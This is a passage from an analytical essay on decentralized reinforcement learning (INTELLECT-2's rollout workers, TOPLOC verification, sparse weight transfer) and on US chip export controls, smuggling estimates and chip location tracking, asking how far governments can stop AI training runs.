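*WeightBridge* (2026), which describes software for the fourth step, makes the same distinction between the training machines, which need strict synchronization, and the machines generating rollouts, which can run independently.

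If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. INTELLECT-2's software discarded such groups, and the workers kept generating attempts until there were enough useful ones. The extra generation increased the share of the work that outsiders could do.

### The machines

Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in the INTELLECT-2 run, but they probably had far fewer owners. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or username, two of whom appear to be co-authors, though the list may be incomplete. The number of owners matters more for resilience than the number of nodes, because a government puts pressure on owners.

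Generating rollouts takes much less memory than training. Training the model takes 512 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per weight. For generating rollouts, the model takes up 64 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight, and fits on one H100. A contributor with gaming cards would need at least three with 24 gigabytes each, which is a lot for a home computer but far less than the eight B200s that each Covenant-72B peer needed.

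Jaghouar and colleagues put the ratio of inference to training compute at about 4 to 1, and measured 4.5 to 1. Taken literally, this means outsiders did about four fifths of the computing. But that is hard to reconcile with the usual formulas, in which generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it. The workers would have had to generate 13 or 14 tokens for every one that the cluster trained on. The filter may have discarded enough tokens to account for the difference. Or the ratio may reflect how much arithmetic the chips could have done in the time they spent. Epoch AI explains that generation takes more chip time than its arithmetic suggests, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

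### Working from old weights

Sending the new weights took 14 minutes on average. In the version of the run with shorter answers, collecting enough checked rollouts took another 22 minutes, and training on them took the cluster 22 more. If these steps had run one after another, a round would have lasted 58 minutes and the cluster would have been idle for 36 of them.

Prime Intellect avoided this by letting the workers use weights that were two rounds old. While the cluster trained on one set of rollouts, the workers generated another. A slightly outdated model can still produce solutions worth learning from. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, rewards rose as fast with a delay of up to four steps as with none.

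This arrangement also lets machines come and go easily. If half the workers drop out, their unfinished rollouts are lost and the next batch takes about twice as long to collect, but the model loses none of its training. *RLBoost* (2025) uses this to save money by generating rollouts on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Each machine fetches the latest weights itself and starts work without holding up the others.

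### Checking the rollouts

A dishonest worker could save effort by running a smaller model or making answers up. INTELLECT-2 guards against this with a method called TOPLOC. As the model generates text, the worker records a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1%. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator can process all the tokens together, while the worker had to produce them one at a time.

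Other checks guard against subtler cheating. A formula assigns the problems so that workers can't pick easy ones. Validators reject answers that stop suspiciously early and look for patterns in the token probabilities that would reveal the use of a smaller model. They test only a random sample, usually within a minute, and a worker that fails is penalized and expelled.

This protection is stronger than Covenant-72B's. Gauntlet could show that a peer's correction was useful but not how the peer had produced it, whereas TOPLOC can establish that a worker ran the right model. Workers can also influence training only through their rollouts, because the trusted cluster computes the gradients.

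The workers ran the programming tests themselves, and the published checks confirm only that a reported score lies within the allowed range. A saboteur could perhaps run the model honestly and then report its wrong answers as correct. Validators could detect this by scoring a sample of the answers again, which takes little compute for math problems.

### A small improvement

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was already good at reasoning. After two weeks of experiments, its results were only slightly better than QwQ-32B's.

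| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The largest gain, on AIME 2024, was equivalent to less than one of the exam's 30 questions. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to the length a user asks for. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model, which Alibaba had already trained extensively by reinforcement learning. That is plausible, since scores on the training problems did rise significantly. Although the run is good evidence that scattered machines can supply usable rollouts, it only weakly supports the claim that they can make a much better model.

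### 85 minutes, or one

Sending out the weights is the only large transfer left. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, it takes

64 billion bytes × 8 bits per byte / 100 million bits per second = 5,120 seconds

or about 85 minutes. The cluster finished a round of training in about 22 minutes, so the weights would be almost four rounds out of date before the worker generated anything. INTELLECT-2's nodes averaged 590 megabits per second, which is more than many homes have.

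Since then, several groups have found that nearly all of this transfer is unnecessary. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why. Reinforcement learning typically changes each weight by only about 0.000003 per step. The cluster keeps four-byte weights, but the workers use versions rounded to two bytes. Near 0.6, neighboring two-byte values are 0.0039 apart, so a weight may have to move in the same direction for about 650 steps before its rounded value changes. In any one step, about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same.

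The cluster can therefore send only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. Unlike the compression in Covenant-72B, this method is lossless, so the worker ends up with the same weights as if it had downloaded them all.

Miahi, who works at Covenant AI, and Belilovsky tested the method over the public internet. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with machines in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and came within 9% of the speed of a single data center with fast internal links. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings on much larger models. The coding-software company Cursor has used the idea commercially. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained a model with a trillion weights while separate clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts.

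| Source | Weights in the model | Full transfer | Reduced transfer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 gigabytes | 108 megabytes | 130-fold |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | About 200 megabytes | 79-fold |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 to 671 billion | Varies | Varies | 60- to 101-fold |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 1 trillion | About 2 terabytes, at two bytes per weight | "A handful of gigabytes" | Several hundredfold |

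The savings that Hu and colleagues measured would cut INTELLECT-2's 85 minutes to between 50 and 85 seconds. A new worker would still have to download the whole model once. After that, an ordinary home connection would be enough, so communication is no longer a strong objection to distributing this kind of work.

### What stays in one place

In INTELLECT-2, only a trusted training cluster could update the model. Prime Intellect also relied on central servers to distribute the weights, keep track of the nodes and assign their work. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the servers that tracked nodes and assigned work are potential single points of failure. They considered letting workers pass the weights to one another, as BitTorrent users do, but decided against it because workers could have seen each other's internet addresses and attacked each other. A government could have stopped the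 run by ordering Prime Intellect to switch off the cluster, without finding any of the 800 nodes.

Somebody else might have been able to continue the run, because every worker had a recent copy of the weights. The 512 gigabytes needed for training would just about fit on one server with eight H100s, though training would be slow. By the same calculation, a model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, which would take 200 H100s to hold. The central part of a reinforcement learning run is therefore easy to replace for a small model but much harder for a large one.

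The update can also be split among trainers to some extent. Miahi and Belilovsky combined their method with DiLoCo and trained models of up to 7 billion weights on four separate trainers, each sending 1.77 gigabytes per exchange instead of 30.5. The models learned about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo. But the trainers could take at most eight steps between exchanges, because longer intervals made the rollouts too outdated. Each trainer also had to be able to train the whole model.

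The run depended most heavily on the model it started from. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much computing that model embodied. Two weeks contain about 916 rounds of 22 minutes. If every rollout were 10,000 tokens long, the cluster would have trained on about 37.5 billion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 37.5 billion ≈ 7.2 × 10^21 operations

Adding 4.5 times as much computing for the rollouts gives a total of about 4 × 10^22 operations. Pretraining a model of the same size on 18 trillion tokens, the amount planned for Marin, would take about 3.5 × 10^24. On these assumptions, the reinforcement learning used about 1% as much computing as the pretraining. A network that can do only the reinforcement learning still needs a company or another network to pretrain the model and publish the weights.

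### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster. The model has 106 billion weights and started from GLM-4.5-Air, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips connected by a 400-gigabit network.

Neither their report nor Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), gives a reason for the change. Reinforcement learning hadn't become harder to distribute. Of the 60 servers in that phase, 16 updated the model and 44 generated rollouts. When Senghaas and colleagues first tried to coordinate the 44 as one system, adding servers soon stopped helping. They then ran each server independently, and output grew in proportion to the number of servers. The software could also have used several clusters.

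Prime Intellect probably trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster for convenience. A company that can rent 512 good chips in one place doesn't have to check strangers' work or wait for slow connections. Prime Intellect's business has also changed. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes a cloud platform for customizing open models, with investors that include Nvidia's venture arm. INTELLECT-3 shows that a leading developer of decentralized reinforcement learning preferred a cluster when it could get one, but not that the method fails.

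Cursor spread its training job across several regions because, according to Ruan and colleagues, no single region had the capacity to host all of it. Training continued through several partial or full outages of the services that generated rollouts. But Cursor distributed the weights through Amazon's cloud storage and hired Fireworks AI to run the model. Its system can survive the failure of a data center, but the companies involved could all be ordered to stop.

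### Serving finished models

Answering users' questions is the same kind of work as generating rollouts, except that the machines don't need new weights. People who serve a model that fits on one machine don't depend on one another, like the owners of leaked LLaMA copies. If a government shut down 900 of a thousand such machines, capacity would fall by 90%, but the other 100 would keep working as before.

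Larger models lose some of this independence. Suppose four home computers each hold a quarter of a model's layers, and passing data from one to the next takes 40 milliseconds. Every token has to go through all four, which takes at least 160 milliseconds, so a user gets about six tokens per second at best. If one of the four goes offline, the others can't answer until another computer takes its place. The delay matters less when nobody is waiting for the answer. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect has split a model across machines this way to generate training data.

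### How much of AI this covers

The strength of this reply depends on the share of computing that goes to reinforcement learning and to serving users, which the leading companies don't routinely publish. If four fifths of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to rollouts, as in INTELLECT-2, outsiders could do 8% of all the computing used to train a model when reinforcement learning takes up a tenth of that total, and 40% when it takes up half.

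Reinforcement learning has become more prominent since 2024, and Jaghouar and colleagues expect rollouts to take a growing share of its compute. Models fail more often as they attempt harder problems, so workers have to generate more attempts for each useful one. The reasoning is sound, though Prime Intellect had a commercial interest in the forecast. INTELLECT-3 doesn't confirm the trend, since it had fewer than three rollout servers for each training server.

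Even a large share would not let a network make a frontier model alone, because it would still need the pretrained model and a cluster to update it. Spreading out the rollouts also doesn't reduce the number of chips required. INTELLECT-3's 44 rollout servers contained 352 H200s, and a network of volunteers would need about as much computing power to generate the same rollouts in the same time.

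## US chip export controls: how far accelerators can be traced

All the AI projects described so far needed accelerators, whether the machines were in one building or on several continents. A government that can't reach a network's owners might still keep them from getting chips. The best test of this is the US export controls, in force since October 2022, that aim to keep advanced accelerators out of China. It is a hard test because the buyers include very rich companies, and Chinese law doesn't forbid selling the chips that American law forbids exporting there.

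### The supply chain and its records

Few companies can make an accelerator. Nvidia, AMD and Google design chips but don't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. According to Kryś and colleagues, this memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell then build the chips into servers, usually eight at a time, and sell them to companies that use them or rent them out.

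The United States has authority over the American companies that design accelerators, and over many foreign factories because they use American technology. It can therefore set conditions on sales to buyers outside its territory. Most governments lack this power. China could force Bitcoin miners to leave its territory in 2021, but it couldn't stop them from running their machines elsewhere.

Each sale produces invoices and customs declarations, and Nvidia also inspects some customers' sites after delivery. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) shows how comparing these records can reveal chips that are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went.

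Renting accelerators leaves more records than buying them. Cloud companies know who pays, how heavily each client uses the machines and how much data the machines exchange. Transformer suggests that governments could have these companies share this information with one another. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia asks for customer lists before it allocates chips to neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators.

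### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department has changed the controls many times. It tightened them in October 2023, and in April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits. The department lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports.

The next changes loosened the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, announced in its *News and Updates* that it would consider licenses for the more powerful H200 case by case. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licenses. In July, the bureau also let the government of the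 United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive accelerators without a license.

Until November, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to send chips to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies above 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100s, and data centers already over that limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

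The same rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Data centers, chip factories and exporters must also find out who owns their customers.

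### How many chips reached China anyway

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It gave the total in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed relative to an H100, so a B200 counts as more than two.

The first method starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up 89% of that total, and no court had ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI then assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling is discovered, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, that would imply that about 1.1 million H100-equivalents were smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is lower, at 530,000, because it discounted for claims that may be false and chips that may never have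 arrived.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by how many chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It took these ranges from earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

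| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from missing chips | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
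| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI's second method also draws on it. A mistake by CNAS would therefore affect all three groups' figures. Epoch AI's first method is the most independent, but it depends heavily on a guess about the share of smuggling that is detected. Before any discounts, the known cases would imply 2.8 million H100-equivalents if 10% of smuggling were detected, and 350,000 if 80% were.

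Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 100,000 chips. A sixfold difference is hard to explain by the innocent reasons that two countries' trade figures often disagree, such as an importer recording where goods were made while an exporter records where they are going next. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

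By April 2026, prosecutors had indicted several Supermicro employees over servers worth $2.5 billion, most of which allegedly went to China. The indictment traces $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025 alone, or about 16,000 chips, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A smaller case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 chips.

Penalties often come years after the goods have shipped. In February 2026 the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for unlicensed shipments to China in 2021 and 2022.

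### What the smuggled chips could do

Epoch AI's middle estimate is 40 times the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and even the bottom of the range is 18 times that number. If one developer had all 660,000 and ran them for 100 days at the speed Meta achieved, it would have

660,000 × 400 trillion operations per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^27 operations

or about 60 times what that model took. In practice many different buyers have the chips, and they use them for serving models as well as for training. Still, the controls have clearly not kept Chinese companies from getting enough chips for a large training run.

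Export controls have made the chips more expensive. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the usual price, according to Epoch AI. Its list of smuggling cases values an H100, with its share of the server, at about $25,000, so Meta's 16,384 H100s would cost some $410 million at the normal price and $610–820 million on the black market. A large company can pay that, but the higher price would be a much bigger obstacle for volunteers, since the eight B200s that each Covenant-72B peer needed already cost roughly a quarter of a million dollars.

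The controls have also kept China's total supply small compared with the world's. The 660,000 in Epoch AI's estimate make up about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3% of the world's. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the accelerators it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

Chinese factories can't make up the difference yet. The Hudson Institute's *AI American Dream* cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The Hudson Institute wants the United States to stay dominant, but even a large error in the estimate would leave China far behind. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes China's shortfall partly to separate controls on chipmaking machines. It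 also expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable.

A state can therefore hold back a whole country's AI industry without being able to prevent any particular training run. A decentralized network would be worse placed than China because it has no government that tolerates the trade and no company with billions to spend. But unlike Chinese buyers, its members in the United States, Europe or Japan can buy accelerators legally, and export rules don't affect chips that people already own there. To stop such a network, those countries would have to restrict how people use chips within their own borders.

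### Finding a chip by signal delay

One way to enforce the controls after a sale is to check where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometers from the server, because the signal has to travel both ways.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in four milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 kilometers away. It can't be in China, because the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds.

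A slow reply proves much less about where a chip is. Messages rarely travel in a straight line, and every device along the route adds a delay, so a chip that answers in 20 milliseconds may be in Hainan or nearby with a bad connection. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighboring data centers.

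The server also has to verify that the right chip answered, so the chip signs its reply with a secret key, which is called attestation. Nvidia says that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support this, so it wouldn't work for the many H100s and H200s already in use. Voltgrid News warns that well-resourced adversaries might still be able to fake a chip's location.

Even a perfect location check would only partly help a government stop a decentralized training run. The chips in such a run have to be online, so they can't avoid the check by staying disconnected, as chips in a private data center could. But a chip bought legally in Texas and used there would pass, and its location doesn't show whose model it is training.

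Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers might train large models on scattered hardware to avoid regulation, and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking and whistleblowing.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspecting the sites, having companies vouch for their chips, or having the chips send location signals. These methods differ greatly in strength. If the final law lets companies choose, some may vouch for their chips on paper instead of checking location signals.

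The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last one needed. Two other bills would go with it: the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%.

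On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, without waiting for the law to require it. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from the servers and the delay of their signals. Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement.

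The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Even if all were B200s, they would make up only a little over 1% of the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. The requirement also leaves out neoclouds in the United States and the big technology companies.

A registry of who owns and uses each chip would go further. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules like those that make banks identify their customers, arguing that the US government can't otherwise know how China uses its computing power. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, intends to go further still by proposing a license to operate advanced accelerators, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. Unlike location checks, such a license could give a government direct control over domestic training runs, because it would apply to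 using a chip as well as moving one.

### Objections to tracking

The chip industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the group, but according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives privately said that of course they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing. The Fleet Intelligence announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

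Security is a more serious concern. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's argument that any secret way into a chip would also be open to hackers. The argument is strong against a switch that disables chips remotely, but weaker against a location check, which only has to report where a chip is. Foster's license would fall between the two, because a chip that needs permission to connect stops being useful when somebody withdraws the permission. Whoever ran the licensing system, or broke into it, might be able to shut down hospitals' and banks' computers along with the training run they were targeting.

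Tracking also affects the privacy of law-abiding businesses. A log of chip locations shows where a company is expanding, and a customer list shows whom it works for. Nvidia's announcement doesn't make clear whether the government would get the data outside audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the sales chief of a server company with honest customers in Malaysia who now face another layer of checks. The sales chief worried about "vilifying an entire region" but was willing to install the software if that helped get shipments approved.

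### Accelerators and the older networks' hardware

The accelerator price in this comparison comes from Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases and includes the chip's share of the server's price. The other prices are rough typical figures.

| | Accelerator | Mining machine | Gaming card | Tor relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $25,000–35,000 | A few thousand dollars | About $2,000 or more for the best | A few dollars a month to rent |
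| Makers | A few designers, most of whom rely on TSMC | A few, mostly Chinese | Mainly Nvidia and AMD, through many brands | Anyone who makes ordinary computers |
| Power draw | 700 watts for an H100, more for newer chips | About 3,500 watts | Around 500 watts | Part of one server's |
| Resale | Many buyers, at a premium in China | Other miners only | Large second-hand market | Nothing to sell |
| Moving it | Easy to ship, but a rack needs data-center power and cooling | By container, to anywhere with cheap power | By parcel | The operator starts a new one elsewhere |

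Accelerators and mining machines differ mostly in degree. An accelerator costs perhaps ten times as much, but both come from a handful of companies, and TSMC also makes chips for Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines. A government with power over TSMC could have tried to restrict mining hardware too. An H100 draws a fifth as much power as a mining machine, so a single accelerator is no easier to find by its electricity use. Large training sites are visible because they hold thousands of accelerators in one place.

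Accelerators aren't especially hard to move either. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers got about 466,000 chips into China in two years despite US export controls. Bitcoin miners moved more machines than that out of China in 2021, but did so legally.

A Bitcoin mining machine can only mine, so police who find one know what it is for, and an owner who can't mine in one country has a strong reason to send it to another. Accelerators can also run a company's chatbot or simulate a drug, so owning one doesn't show that it is used for training. Because of these other uses, a general ban on accelerators would be very costly, but a training network also has to compete for every chip with buyers who may pay more.

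Tor differs in kind as well. Almost any computer can be a relay, so a government has no supply to cut off.

Gaming cards are closer to accelerators in capability but are sold more like ordinary computers. Pluralis-8B's contributors used them for training, though a large model would need tens of thousands. Shops sell them to millions of people who want to play games, mostly without asking about other uses. A registry would have to include all those buyers or miss some of the hardware that a decentralized network can use.
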